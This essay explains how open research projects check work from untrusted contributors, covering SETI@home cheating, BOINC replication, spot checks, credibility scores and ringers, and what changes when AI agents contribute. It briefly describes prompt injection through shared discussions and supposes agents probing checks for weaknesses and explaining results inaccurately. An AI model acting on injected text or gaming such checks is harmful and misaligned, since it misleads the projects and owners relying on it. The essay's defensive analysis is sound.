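# Accepting contributions from untrusted agents in open collaborative research

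## What can go wrong when an open project accepts work from strangers?

An open collaborative research project publishes a problem and takes contributions from people and programs that its organisers did not choose and usually do not know. Some projects need computing power, and others need ideas, proofs or code. A home computer may analyse a portion of the radio-telescope data for SETI@home, which searches for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. A mathematician or an amateur may post a lemma, a small result used in a longer proof, in the blog comments of a Polymath project, where volunteers work together on an unsolved problem. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and act by itself, may submit a geometric construction to EinsteinArena, a website that scores such submissions automatically.

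In *Coase’s Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2002) gave an early general account of why such projects can work. He argued that people often know better than any manager which task suits them, so a project gains by letting them choose, provided it can filter out those who misjudge themselves. He added that the work must divide into modules, most of them small, which the project can check and assemble with little effort. A project that can't easily keep out incompetent or malicious contributions either fails to assemble its product or comes under the control of whoever assembles it, and then volunteers lose their reason to contribute.

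An untrusted contributor here means a person, computer or AI agent whose work the project will not accept without checking it. The term doesn't imply that the contributor has done anything wrong. Most volunteer computing projects run on the BOINC software platform. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes BOINC's design principle as treating everything except the project's own servers as unreliable, "even maliciously so".

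### Faulty, careless and dishonest work

Bad work is faulty, careless or dishonest. It is faulty when equipment or software malfunctions without the contributor's knowledge. It is careless when the contributor could have got the answer right, or could have noticed that the task was too hard, but didn't. It is dishonest when the contributor misrepresents how they made it, for example by submitting an invented number as if they had calculated it.

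Volunteer computing projects have had problems with faulty equipment, careless volunteers and dishonest ones. *SETI@home* (2025), the project's own account of its data processing, lists hardware errors from overheating and overclocking (running a processor above its rated speed), bugs in particular versions of the program, and hacking by volunteers who wanted credit for jobs they had not done. *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) adds incorrect modifications to the software, and notes that keen participants often try to raise their project ranking. Some incorrect modifications are careless rather than dishonest, as when a volunteer breaks the program while trying to make it faster.

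To measure how common errors were, Kondo and colleagues ran a test application on several thousand volunteers' computers for three months in 2006 and analysed about 600 machines that had supplied more than a week of computing time. About 35% of these machines returned at least one corrupt result. The average error rate was only 0.2%, and a tenth of the erring machines produced 70% of the errors. These figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers checked only for malformed files and impossible values, so they would have missed a plausible wrong answer. They also could not tell whether an error came from a malfunction, altered software or malice, and most projects have the same difficulty.

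The cause of a wrong answer determines which checks will work. Two computers that overheat independently will rarely produce the same wrong number, so comparing their answers exposes the fault. But a bug in a program they both run may give both the same wrong number. A dishonest contributor can study the check and adapt to it, or collude with others to return the same false answer. Kondo and colleagues warn that the usual mathematical guarantees for comparing answers assume independent errors and may fail against a coordinated attack.

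### Four kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is a false result in the project's record. A low error rate protects a project less than it seems to, because projects combine many results. Kondo and colleagues consider a computation of 1,000 jobs in ten batches, where a single error ruins a batch. To hold the overall error rate to 1%, each result must have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. They measured an error rate of 0.2%. At that rate, a project that accepted 1,000 results unchecked should expect two errors, and would have roughly an 86% chance of at least one.

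A false result does more harm when later work builds on it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models that includes a test of finding errors in mathematics papers, notes that such errors can go undetected for years despite refereeing and mislead the papers that depend on them. Open projects publish work in progress for others to build on, so mistakes are reused sooner. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe this kind of sharing as the purpose of EinsteinArena, where any agent can download the best solutions so far and continue from them.

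Bad work also uses up reviewers' time, even when they reject all of it. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, reports that in the Polymath projects each additional participant raised the odds of a mistake, and the only protection was a moderator who carefully checked everything and became the bottleneck. Scientific journals are under similar pressure. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites figures from the publisher Elsevier, whose submissions rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. On one large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the period the data cover, so researchers may be reviewing as much as before while demand has grown.

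Finally, a contribution can damage the project's computers or harm the people who use them. Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, identifies two routes. One is code that runs during checking. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and building a Lean project runs code that its author supplied. The other is prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI agent reading it do something the agent's owner did not intend. The agent works with its owner's files and credentials, so a message in a shared discussion can harm a member who never opened it. *Prove2Me* (2026), which presents an open platform for formal proofs by AI agents, acknowledges that open submission "inevitably invites low-quality or malicious content". Checking the mathematics does not remove this danger,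 because a correct proof can come with a harmful build script.

### Two errors and a cost

A project can err by accepting a wrong contribution into the record as correct (a false acceptance) or by turning away a valid one (a wrongful refusal). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong contributions that the project accepts, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of valid contributions that it refuses. Deciding also takes computing time or hours of expert attention. A project could avoid all wrongful refusals by accepting everything, or all false acceptances by refusing everything, without checking any contributions. It is harder to keep both rates low with the computing time and expert attention available.

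Wrongful refusals attract less notice because nobody sees the lost results, but they can deprive a project of a lot of valid work. Kondo and colleagues estimated what would happen if a volunteer computing project expelled every machine that had ever returned an error and discarded its earlier work. The project would lose about 40% of its valid output, although the expelled machines had been wrong less than 1% of the time on average. Expelling only the worst tenth of them would remove 70% of the errors and lose less than 5% of the output.

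Whether it is worse to accept bad work or to refuse good work depends on the project. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study the search for solutions to hard open problems, where valid solutions are rare and rejecting one may mean losing a discovery. They therefore limit how often valid solutions are rejected and, within that limit, try to reject as many invalid ones as possible before a human expert looks at the rest. They also point out that accuracy is a poor measure here, because a filter that rejects everything will be right nearly every time. The maintainers of a library of finished theorems would reasonably worry more about accepting bad work, since users can work around a missing theorem much more easily than a false one.

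The reliability of the record depends on the share of submissions that are valid, as well as on the check's error rates. Suppose one submission in ten is valid, and the check rejects 5% of valid submissions and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, the project accepts 95 of the 100 valid ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so almost a third of its record is false.

### The cost of checking and the cost of producing

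Whether a project can check every contribution it receives depends on how long a contribution takes to check relative to how long it takes to produce. In a simplified example, contributors put in 400 hours a week and reviewers put in 40. A check takes two hours and is always right, and one submission in ten is valid. If a submission takes 20 hours to produce, the ratio of checking time to production time is 0.1. Twenty submissions then arrive each week, and the reviewers check them all and find two valid results.

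Now suppose that better tools cut production to one hour, which raises the ratio to 2. The same contributors send 400 submissions a week, and reading them all would take 800 hours. The reviewers still have 40, so they read 20 submissions and, on average, still find two valid results. Another 38 valid results sit unread in the pile. A twentyfold increase in output has added nothing to the record. In general:

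share of submissions checked = reviewers' hours ÷ (contributors' hours × ratio)

Here, the share of submissions the project can review has dropped from 100% to 5%. The project can accept the rest unread and let in bad work, reject the rest unread and turn away good work, or find a check that takes less effort.

An automatic filter ahead of the human reviewers is one such check. Nie and colleagues give a formula for what it saves. Let *p* be the share of submissions that are valid, *t* the share of invalid submissions that the filter rejects, and *f* the share of valid submissions that it wrongly rejects. Then:

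human reviews per valid result kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

Without a filter, the project above needs ten reviews for each valid result. A filter that rejects 80% of invalid submissions and 5% of valid ones reduces that to about 2.9, so the same 40 hours of reviewing yield roughly seven valid results instead of two. Most of the week's valid work still goes unread.

The calculation assumes that one in ten submissions will still be valid when work becomes easy to produce. Achim's economic model of journal reviewing is a reason to expect worse. Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope. Scope is a useful sign of quality as long as ambitious work takes a lot of effort, because weaker researchers then struggle to imitate stronger ones. As production gets easier, scope becomes a less reliable sign. Beyond a certain point, verified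 knowledge stops growing and can fall, even if the editor responds as well as possible, and reviewers volunteer less time because they expect less to come of it. If the editor can observe quality directly, easier production never reduces verified knowledge. The result is theoretical and concerns journals, but the model's central assumption fits open projects at least as well, since their maintainers often know even less about who is submitting.

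The effort needed to check a contribution, relative to the effort of producing it, varies widely between kinds of work. In volunteer computing, the simplest check is to run the job again on another machine, which takes as much computing as the original job. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2018) notes that this at least halves a project's effective capacity. A program can test a finished geometric construction with far less effort than it takes to find one. An informal mathematical argument needs an expert reader, who doesn't read any faster when arguments become easier to write. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports the mathematician's view that the bottleneck for this last kind of work is moving to verification.

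### Two traditions of working with strangers

Volunteer computing and open mathematics dealt with untrusted contributors long before AI agents arrived. Both started by keeping a public record and asking for no credentials. Anderson describes the computers in a BOINC project as "anonymous and untrusted", and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who founded Polymath in 2009, invited "anybody who had anything whatsoever to say about the problem". BOINC lets projects publish profiles and leader boards. Polymath worked through blogs and a wiki, on the model of Linux and Wikipedia, as Gowers and Michael Nielsen explained in an article excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009).

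BOINC projects and open mathematics projects both reward contributors with credit. BOINC projects award points only for results that have passed validation. In mathematics the reward is recognition, and Gowers's original proposal, quoted in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, addressed the worry that somebody might take an idea from the discussion and rush to publish alone. Gowers answered that blogs and wikis are completely public, along with their entire history. Credit attracts volunteers, but it also gives some of them a reason to cheat, as happened at SETI@home.

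The traditions differ in what contributors send. Einstein@Home, a BOINC project, had collected about 176 million results in a single search for radio pulsars by 2013. The results came in a standard form, so a program could compare two computers' answers to the same job, and no knowledge of astronomy was needed. Gowers instead asked about problems that do not "naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*. Dozens of mathematicians wrote thousands of comments in the first Polymath project. There was usually no second copy of an argument to compare with the first, so somebody had to read it and judge. The contrast was never complete, since Tao, who joined at once, thought the most suitable problems were those that did break into simpler pieces for people to work on in parallel. Still, a project that compares uniform answers can check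 more of them by adding computers, while a project that judges unique arguments needs more experts.

AI agents can submit both kinds of work, and they weaken some of the protections that each tradition relied on. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that earlier changes in how science checks its work all assumed human contributors, whom others could question and punish. An agent can explore thousands of possibilities at once and run unsupervised for days or weeks, so its work takes less effort to produce and there is more behind each result to inspect. It will answer questions about its work, but the answers may not reflect how it reached the result. It has no career or reputation to lose, and the person behind it may also be hard to hold accountable, since EinsteinArena does not require anyone to disclose who created or operates an agent. Agents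 can also search for weaknesses in the checks, and several agents built on the same language model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers used to be.

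## How did volunteer computing catch fabricated results?

Volunteer computing projects caught fabricated results mainly by replication. They gave the same job to computers owned by different people and accepted an answer only when enough computers agreed. SETI@home came to depend on this method because it could not tell which program had produced a result.

### Cheating at SETI@home

SETI@home opened in May 1999 and, according to *SETI@home*, peaked at about one million active participants. Volunteers installed a program called the client. It downloaded a work unit (a short recording from the telescope, covering a narrow band of frequencies), searched it for signals and sent back a list of what it found. The project's website ranked volunteers by how much computing they had contributed.

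Some people modified the SETI@home client to get through work units faster. *The SETI@Home Protocol* (Andersen, 2000), a set of notes from a meeting of an MIT reading group on computer security, describes several modified clients that were faster than the official one but less accurate. The programmers had not released the source code for their patches. According to the notes, Microsoft had put out its own version for Windows NT to improve its ranking. SETI@home asked both Microsoft and the people distributing a patch to stop.

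Other volunteers tried to get credit without doing the work. Patch-free-Processing's *Quotations December 1999* (2001) archives newsgroup posts by the SETI@home team. In it, Eric Korpela, a scientist on the project, wrote that the server looked for results sent in more than once and for results with an altered header, the part of the file that describes the data. The server also did not count work units returned in less than ten minutes. Each check dealt with a trick the staff already knew about.

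SETI@home had signed up three million users by May 2001. *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (Biersdorfer, 2001) reported that people appeared to have tampered with fewer than 1% of the work units. Yet David Anderson, who coordinated the project and later created BOINC, estimated that in some months it had devoted half of its resources to catching cheats. The cheats' only apparent motive was a higher place in the ranking. Anderson said it was fairly easy to reject a cheat's work and cancel the account, but the cheat could then open another one.

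The effort was out of proportion to the cheating because the staff did not know which 1% of the results to distrust. By Korpela's count, only four people ran SETI@home from day to day, all of them half-time. He did most of the database work to track down hackers and mark their results invalid, while also writing a new search for pulsed signals. The team would have included that search in version 2.0 of the client, but most of the programming effort went into making the client harder to patch. A small amount of cheating therefore delayed the science, apart from any false results it put into the record.

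### Why the server could not recognise a modified client

The server received only a file of results. Matt Lebofsky, another member of the team, wrote in December 1999 that "we can't tell if results are from patched clients or not". Users of the patch believed it was safe and accurate. Lebofsky replied that the project did not know whether it was, and that the patch's creator had refused to make the patch identify itself to the server.

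A dishonest programmer would have had no reason to agree to this request. The project could have made the official client attach a password to each result, but volunteers have a copy of the client and full control of the computer it runs on. With enough effort, they can find the password and attach it to any result. Making the client harder to patch increases that effort, but the server still depends on a message that the volunteer's own machine produces.

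The MIT group considered several alternatives. A complete record of the computer's memory at every step would prove the client had done the work but would be far too large to send. A work unit that good and bad clients would answer differently would also have helped, but nobody had found one. Abolishing the ranking would remove the main reason for using a modified client. However, the ranking helped keep volunteers interested, and abolishing it would not stop anyone who wanted to forge or hide a signal.

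Anderson told Biersdorfer that it was "really, really hard" to be sure a result came from the official program. Even a good test of whether a computer had done its work, such as a ringer, would not guarantee a correct answer. The project therefore processed each piece of data several times and compared the results.

Once a project compares answers, it no longer needs to know which program produced them. BOINC lets volunteers compile their own version of a project's program, or get one from a third party, if the project has published its source code. Anderson notes that projects allowing this usually supply reference jobs with known outputs so that volunteers can test their versions. In 1999, SETI@home was trying to stop people from distributing modified clients, but it later adopted many of the versions that volunteers wrote for graphics processors and particular kinds of chip.

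### Replication, step by step

In *A brief history of BOINC*, Anderson recalls writing the central part of the platform in a few months in late 2001 and early 2002. SETI@home moved to it in 2005, the year in which Einstein@Home started on the same platform. Replication with a quorum of two works as follows:

1. The server creates a job and prepares two copies of it.
2. It sends the copies to computers that belong to different volunteers, with a deadline for each. Einstein@Home typically allows two weeks.
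3. When both answers have arrived, a program called the validator compares them. If they agree, the server records one of them as the job's official result.
4. If they disagree, or if a computer reports an error or misses its deadline, the server sends another copy to a different volunteer. It continues until two answers agree or the job reaches a limit on the number of copies.
5. The server gives credit to the volunteers whose answers agreed.

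BOINC sends each user at most one copy of any job, to stop one person from supplying both answers to it. As Anderson explained in 2004, a cheat could otherwise request many jobs, find the copies of the same job and return matching fabrications. Someone with several accounts can still try this, which is a form of collusion.

In the early version of BOINC, each computer claimed credit based on a speed test and its running time, so a volunteer could do the work honestly but exaggerate the claim. Projects dealt with this by granting every correct result either the average or the lowest of the amounts claimed for that job.

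Einstein@Home compared results from three computers for each job in its first year. It then reduced the number to two, which saved at least a third of the computing time for each job. SETI@home later used adaptive replication, which checks reliable computers less often, to reduce duplicate work to a few percent of its capacity.

### When do two answers agree?

Two computers can run the same program correctly and return slightly different numbers, because different processors and mathematical libraries round the last digits differently. These differences accumulate over a long calculation. A validator that required identical files would reject many correct results, so projects usually allow a small difference. At SETI@home, two reports of a signal had to agree on its frequency to within 0.1 Hz and on its power to within 1%.

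If the tolerance is too tight, the project rejects valid answers and has to send out more copies, and if it is too loose, the project accepts wrong answers that happen to be close. The project can never detect an error smaller than the tolerance. At SETI@home, for example, a client that misstated a signal's power by half a percent would pass. Such an error does no harm if the scientists don't need greater precision, so a project should set its tolerance by how much error its later analysis can accept as well as by how much results from honest computers differ.

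In Einstein@Home's search for radio pulsars, each computer tested a stretch of telescope data against several thousand possible orbits and returned a list of the 100 strongest candidates. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* describes two stages of validation. The validator first checked that each file had 100 lines of seven valid numbers, that the numbers fell within set ranges and that the candidates were in the right order. Slightly less than 1% of results failed these checks. It then compared the files that had passed with each other, and slightly less than 0.5% of results failed this comparison. The first stage, which needed no second computer, therefore caught about two-thirds of the invalid results.

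The validator tried to match each line of one list with a line of the other, and the measured values had to agree to within one part in 100,000. The weakest candidates were barely distinguishable from noise, and a rounding difference could push one of them off the end of a list. The validator therefore allowed an unmatched line if that candidate might only just have missed the other computer's top 100.

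The developers also tried to reduce the differences at their source. They built the Windows, Mac and Linux versions with the same compiler, and they gave ordinary processors and graphics processors the same table of precomputed values. Even so, one program's results on two makes of graphics card matched each other less closely than they matched the results of a different program written for one of those makes.

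Tolerances do not work for every calculation. In a simulation of moving molecules, a difference in the last digit of one position changes the next collision slightly, and the change keeps growing. Two honest computers can end up with completely different arrangements, which no reasonable tolerance would cover. *Homogeneous Redundancy* (Taufer, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) presented a way to check such simulations. The server sorts computers into classes whose members produce identical results for the program. It sends the first copy of a job to any suitable computer and all later copies to computers in that computer's class. The validator can then require identical answers.

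BOINC has two ways of defining these classes, a coarse one based on operating system and processor maker and a finer one that also uses the processor model. Narrower classes make identical answers more likely but leave fewer computers that can take the second copy. They also make the two computers more alike, so a fault in one type of processor is more likely to affect both answers.

Identical answers from this method show that two computers ran the simulation as instructed, but not that the simulation supports a scientific conclusion. *Avoiding False Positive Conclusions in Molecular Simulation* describes 100 runs with identical settings for each of two molecular systems. Conclusions drawn from a single run were often not reproducible, and the paper recommends at least five to ten runs.

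### How often does a false answer get through?

The false acceptance rate of a quorum of two depends on how many answers are false and how often false answers match. Suppose a share *f* of all answers is false, each answer is false independently of the others, and, in the worst case, any two false answers to the same job match.

The server accepts a false answer immediately if the first two answers are both false, which has probability *f*². If exactly one of the first two is false, which has probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), the server sends out a third copy. The third answer is false with probability *f*, and it then outvotes the correct one. Adding the two cases gives:

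false acceptance rate = *f*² + 2*f*(1 − *f*) × *f* = *f*²(3 − 2*f*)

If 5% of answers are false, the project accepts a false result on 0.73% of jobs, and if 10% are false, on 2.8%. Doubling the share of false answers almost quadruples the rate of false acceptance, so replication works best when most contributors are already reliable. When half of the answers are false, replication gives no protection, and above half it increases the share of false results accepted. The MIT group considered a case in which cheats controlled two-thirds of the clients. By this formula, the project would accept a false result on 74% of its jobs.

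Kondo and colleagues generalize the formula to larger quorums. They also show that when errors are common, increasing the quorum reduces false results only slowly. If 20% of answers are false, more than 1% of jobs still end with a false result at a quorum of six.

Invented answers usually don't match. Let *c* be the probability that two false answers to the same job agree. A false result can then enter the record only if two false answers arrive before two correct ones and also happen to match. When *c* is small, this gives approximately:

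false acceptance rate ≈ 3*cf*² / (1 − *f*)²

The table compares the worst case with a case in which one in a thousand pairs of false answers would match. Its first row uses the average error rate that Kondo and colleagues measured on volunteers' computers.

| Share of answers that are false | Quorum of two, false answers always match | Quorum of three, false answers always match | Quorum of two, false answers match 1 time in 1,000 |
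|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 job in 83,000 | 1 in 12.5 million | 1 in 83 million |
| 5% | 1 in 138 | 1 in 860 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 36 | 1 in 117 | 1 in 27,000 |

When 5% or 10% of answers are false, making false answers unlikely to match reduces errors far more than raising the quorum from two to three does, and it requires much less computing. If false answers never match, the server sends out copies of a job until it has two correct answers, which takes an average of 2.1 copies when 5% of answers are false and 2.2 when 10% are. A quorum of three needs at least three copies of every job.

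A fabricated Einstein@Home result would rarely match a genuine one by accident, because its 100 candidates would have to agree with another volunteer's list to one part in 100,000. Two cheats working separately would have practically no chance of producing the same file. The formula's assumption of independence also seems reasonable for ordinary faults, since Kondo and colleagues found no sign that errors on different machines were correlated.

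A project can't measure its false acceptance rate from its own validation records. Einstein@Home could count the answers that failed the comparison, but two false answers that matched would have been recorded as a success.

### Jobs whose answer is nearly always "no"

Fabricated answers easily match honest ones when a job has only two possible answers. Suppose a project tests whether large numbers are prime, and one in a thousand is. A cheat who returns "not prime" every time, without calculating anything, will be right 99.9% of the time. Nearly all of these answers will match an honest volunteer's answers to the same jobs, so the cheat will get almost full credit.

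The project exists to find primes, but its overall error rate would hide how many it misses. If a tenth of all answers come from cheats of this kind, the worst-case formula applies to the numbers that really are prime, and the project misses 2.8% of them. Measured over all the jobs, the false acceptance rate is only 28 in a million.

SETI@home had a similar problem, because most of its work units contained nothing of interest. Korpela wrote that both errors and fraud were most likely to take the form of a null result, a report that the client had found nothing. According to Patch-free-Processing, most of the duplicate processing was therefore meant to catch missed signals. The staff would re-examine a reported signal anyway to rule out radio interference, but they had no such reason to recheck a work unit that two volunteers had reported as empty.

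The remedy Anderson describes is to make the program also return a value that depends on the intermediate results of the calculation. A primality test might return the number it had reached halfway through, along with its final yes or no. Honest computers will return the same halfway number. A cheat can't get it without doing at least half the calculation, and two cheats who guess will almost certainly guess differently. In the formula above, the extra output reduces *c* from almost one to almost zero.

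Einstein@Home's list of 100 candidates had the same effect. The project's program set the threshold for a candidate low enough that even pure noise would fill the list, so no volunteer could plausibly report finding nothing. An honest report of noise contained hundreds of numbers that a volunteer could get only by running the calculation.

### What agreement between computers leaves unchecked

Replication can't reveal a bug that both computers share, so SETI@home's staff also tested the program on data containing known signals. They made artificial work units with a signal hidden in noise, and they transmitted a steady tone into the telescope's receiver and looked for it in the results. When they ran the program on a recording of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, it found the spacecraft's signal at the expected frequency and position.

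Einstein@Home found 158 pulsars in the data from one of the telescope's instruments, and astronomers already knew about 156 of them. These rediscoveries showed that the program, the volunteers' computers and the validator together could find real signals.

Replication would work the same way if an AI agent ran the project's program on the project's data, because the validator checks only the answer. It is harder to apply when agents design their own analyses, because two good analyses of the same data may give different answers, and no numerical tolerance can determine which differences matter. Shared mistakes among the agents would also move the false acceptance rate closer to the worst case in the table.

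### Folding@home's signed software

Folding@home, a Stanford University project that simulates how proteins fold, relied on protecting its software and data. In a thread on the project's forum, *protection against foul computing*, a volunteer asked whether the server could recognise a result from a tampered client. Another suggested giving each job to two teams and comparing the answers, which would halve the project's speed. A third argued there was no need to waste resources on duplicates, and quoted the project's description of its security. According to that description, volunteers could get the software only from Stanford's website. The client checked all incoming data and outgoing results against 2048-bit digital signatures, and if a signature didn't match, it threw the data away and started again.

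A digital signature is a code calculated from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since the holder of the secret key signed it. This works well for files the project sends out, because the secret key never leaves the project. The volunteer knows that the software comes from Stanford and that nobody has added anything harmful to it. BOINC signs its projects' programs for the same reason.

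Signatures are much weaker evidence about the results that volunteers send back. If the client signs a result, the secret key has to be on the volunteer's computer, where a determined person can find it. That person could also change the numbers in memory before the client signs them. SETI@home had this problem with its patched clients. Signatures also don't detect faulty hardware, because if an overheated processor makes a mistake, the client will still produce a valid signature for the wrong answer.

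Folding@home had two other protections, both dependent on the kind of science it was doing. One forum member explained that an error on unstable hardware would drive the simulation into a physically impossible state. The program would then stop early, and the server would give the job to somebody else. This probably catches large errors better than small ones, since a small error may send the simulation along another plausible path.

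The same member pointed out that each project combined hundreds or thousands of simulated paths, so a false one would stand out or make little difference. This argument is sound for averages. If researchers estimate how often a protein folds from 1,000 runs, five fabricated runs can change the estimate by at most half a percentage point. They need many runs anyway because single simulations are so unreliable, so a second computer may be more useful for a new run than for repeating an old one.

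The argument is weaker when the researchers are looking for something rare. If a protein folds in only three of 1,000 honest runs, five fabricated successes would more than double the apparent rate. Discarding unusual runs would also discard the real successes. Instead, the project could repeat just the eight runs that reported folding, on the same type of computer as the originals, and check that the results match exactly. This would expose the five fabrications using less than 1% of the computing time of the original runs.

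## How much of the work has to be checked?

SETI@home at first used half of its computing power for replication. According to the paper *SETI@home*, the project gradually exempted computers that had returned several confirmed results in a row, to reduce this to a few percent. If a computer's result disagreed with another's or contained impossible values, the project stopped trusting that computer until it had returned a number of valid results.

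Random checks save computing because the project uses them to judge contributors as well as results. A computer that has passed 50 random checks is unlikely to be getting many of its other jobs wrong. This reasoning works well for faulty equipment, which fails at the same rate whether or not anyone is checking, but less well for people, who may recognise the checks or behave honestly only until the project trusts them.

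### Spot checks

The simplest way to check less is to verify a random share of each contributor's jobs. If the project checks each job with probability *q*, a contributor who fakes *k* jobs escapes every check with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Therefore:

chance of catching the contributor = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 10%, the project has a 10% chance of catching someone who fakes one job and an 88% chance of catching someone who fakes 20. But on average it checks only two of those 20 jobs, so it also needs a way to deal with the other 18.

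Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, proposed that when a contributor fails a check, the project should discard everything that contributor has sent in the current batch of jobs and bar ("blacklist") the account. A false result then enters the record only if the contributor who sent it reaches the end of the batch without failing a check.

Sarmenta calculated how much a cheat can still achieve. Suppose a share *f* of contributors are cheats, each contributor handles *n* jobs in a batch, and each cheat fakes a share *s* of them at random. On any one job, the project catches the cheat with probability *qs*, so the cheat survives the batch with probability (1 − *qs*)ⁿ. The honest contributors all survive. This gives an upper limit on the share of accepted results that are false:

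false share < *s* × *f*(1 − *qs*)ⁿ / (1 − *f*)

A cheat who fakes every job will probably not last long, and one who fakes very few will do little harm. The limit is highest when *s* = 1/(*q*(*n* + 1)), which means faking about 1/*q* jobs however long the batch is. The cheat then has a chance of about 1/*e*, or 37%, of surviving, where *e* is the constant 2.718. Putting this value of *s* into the formula gives the worst case:

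false share < *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/(*qne*)

Suppose 5% of contributors are cheats, each contributor handles 100 jobs, and the project checks 10% of jobs. A cheat's best plan is then to fake about ten jobs, and at most 0.19% of the accepted results are false. The checks add about 11% to the computing. A quorum of two more than doubles the computing and would let through 0.73% in its own worst case.

Spot checks are less suitable when a project needs a very low error rate, because halving the limit on the error rate requires doubling *n*. In this example, reducing the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take batches of about 19,000 jobs per contributor. The calculation assumes that expelled cheats do not return.

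### New accounts

Someone whose account is barred can open another. Sarmenta noted in 2001 that anyone could get a new email address in minutes. Blocking IP addresses didn't work either, because many providers gave their customers a different address for each connection. Asking for a home address and telephone number would discourage cheats but would probably drive away many honest volunteers.

Suppose each cheat now leaves after *l* jobs and returns under another name. Sarmenta's approximate limit becomes:

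false share < *f*/(*ql*)

With 5% cheats and 10% of jobs checked, the limit on the error rate is 0.5% if a cheat's accounts last for 100 jobs. If they last for only ten, it is 5%, which is no better than accepting everything unchecked. Increasing the batch size no longer lowers the limit. In the extreme case, a cheat uses a new account for each false result, and 90% of those results get through.

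The project can respond by making new accounts less useful. Sarmenta suggested that newcomers might have to wait for the next batch, so a cheat gains nothing by leaving early, although honest newcomers would have to wait too. A project could also ignore an account's results until the account has passed at least one check. Sarmenta added that the server could keep sending jobs to a cheat it has caught and secretly discard the answers, so the cheat has no reason to open another account.

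These measures matter more if the contributors are AI agents, because a person who runs many agents could probably also automate opening accounts.

### Credibility scores

A project also has to decide how far to trust contributors who have not failed a check. Sarmenta's method gives every result a credibility, an estimate of the probability that it is correct. The project accepts a result once its credibility reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 99.9% and the estimates are sound, on average no more than one accepted result in 1,000 will be wrong.

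A newcomer's results have a credibility of 1 − *f*, the share of contributors who are honest. After a contributor has passed *k* checks, and if the project can't keep expelled cheats from returning, the formula is:

credibility = 1 − *f*/*k*

A cheat who fakes one job in *k* will pass about *k* checks before failing one. A contributor who has passed *k* checks is therefore unlikely to be faking much more than one job in *k*, and the probability that they are a cheat is only *f*. If 20% of contributors are cheats (*f* = 0.2), credibility starts at 80%, rises to 96.7% after six checks and reaches 99.9% after 200.

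When several contributors have done the same job, the project combines their scores by calculating how probable each possibility is, such as one answer being right and the others wrong, or all of them being wrong. If two contributors who have each passed six checks disagree, each answer has a credibility of 49%, so the project sends the job to somebody else. In another of Sarmenta's examples, a contributor who has passed six checks agrees with one who has passed 125, while a third who has passed three disagrees. The majority's answer has a credibility of 99.92%.

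Combining spot checks with agreement between contributors is much more efficient than using either alone. A single contributor would have to pass 200,000 spot checks to reach a one-in-a-million chance of error, but two contributors who have passed 200 each can reach it by giving the same answer. Sarmenta simulated 200 contributors, a fifth of them cheats, working through ten batches of 10,000 jobs. With credibility scores, the project reached an error rate of one in a million using about three times as much computing as an unchecked project. He calculated that ordinary majority voting would have needed 32 times as much as an unchecked project.

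Without spot checks, all contributors have the same credibility, and the method becomes a voting rule. The project keeps sending out copies of a job until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. Sarmenta called this margin-based voting, also known as iterative redundancy. If 5% of answers are false and all the false ones match, a project that requires a lead of two votes accepts a false result on one job in 362 and uses an average of 2.2 copies per job. With a quorum of two, it accepts a false result on one job in 138 and uses an average of 2.1 copies. The difference arises when the first two answers disagree, because one more vote then decides the job under a quorum of two.

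### Ringers

Ordinary spot checks, like replication, are easy to pass on jobs whose answer is nearly always "no". To catch a cheat who always reports finding nothing, the project has to check jobs whose correct answer is "yes", but Sarmenta points out that it may know few or no such jobs. If it keeps reusing the few it has, a careful cheat will learn to recognise them.

*Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, by Szajda, Lawson and Owen, describes a solution that the cryptographers Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov proposed in 2001 for certain kinds of search. For example, a project might have a message and its encrypted form, and want to find the key used to encrypt it. The project gives each contributor a range of keys to try.

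1. The project picks a few keys at random from the contributor's range and encrypts the message with each of them. These keys are the ringers.
2. It mixes the resulting texts with the encrypted text it really wants to match, and sends the whole list to the contributor.
3. The contributor tries every key in the range and reports any that produces a text on the list.
4. The project gives credit only if the report includes every ringer.

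The project can make each ringer with a single encryption. The contributor can't tell which texts on the list come from ringers, because encrypting a message with a known key is easy but working back to the key is not. This also makes it risky to hide a discovery, since the key the contributor leaves out might be a ringer.

If a contributor searches a share *s* of the range and then stops, each ringer has a probability *s* of lying in the part already searched. With *n* ringers:

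chance of catching the contributor = 1 − *s*ⁿ

With ten ringers, the project has a 65% chance of catching a contributor who does only 90% of the work and a 99.9% chance of catching one who does only half of it.

The formula assumes that the contributor doesn't know how many ringers there are. Someone who knows there are ten can stop after finding the tenth and still get full credit. On average, this skips half of the work if there is one ringer and an eleventh if there are ten. The real key may be in the part that nobody searched. The project should therefore vary the number of ringers. It can also add texts that match no key in the range, so that the contributor can't work out the number from the length of the list.

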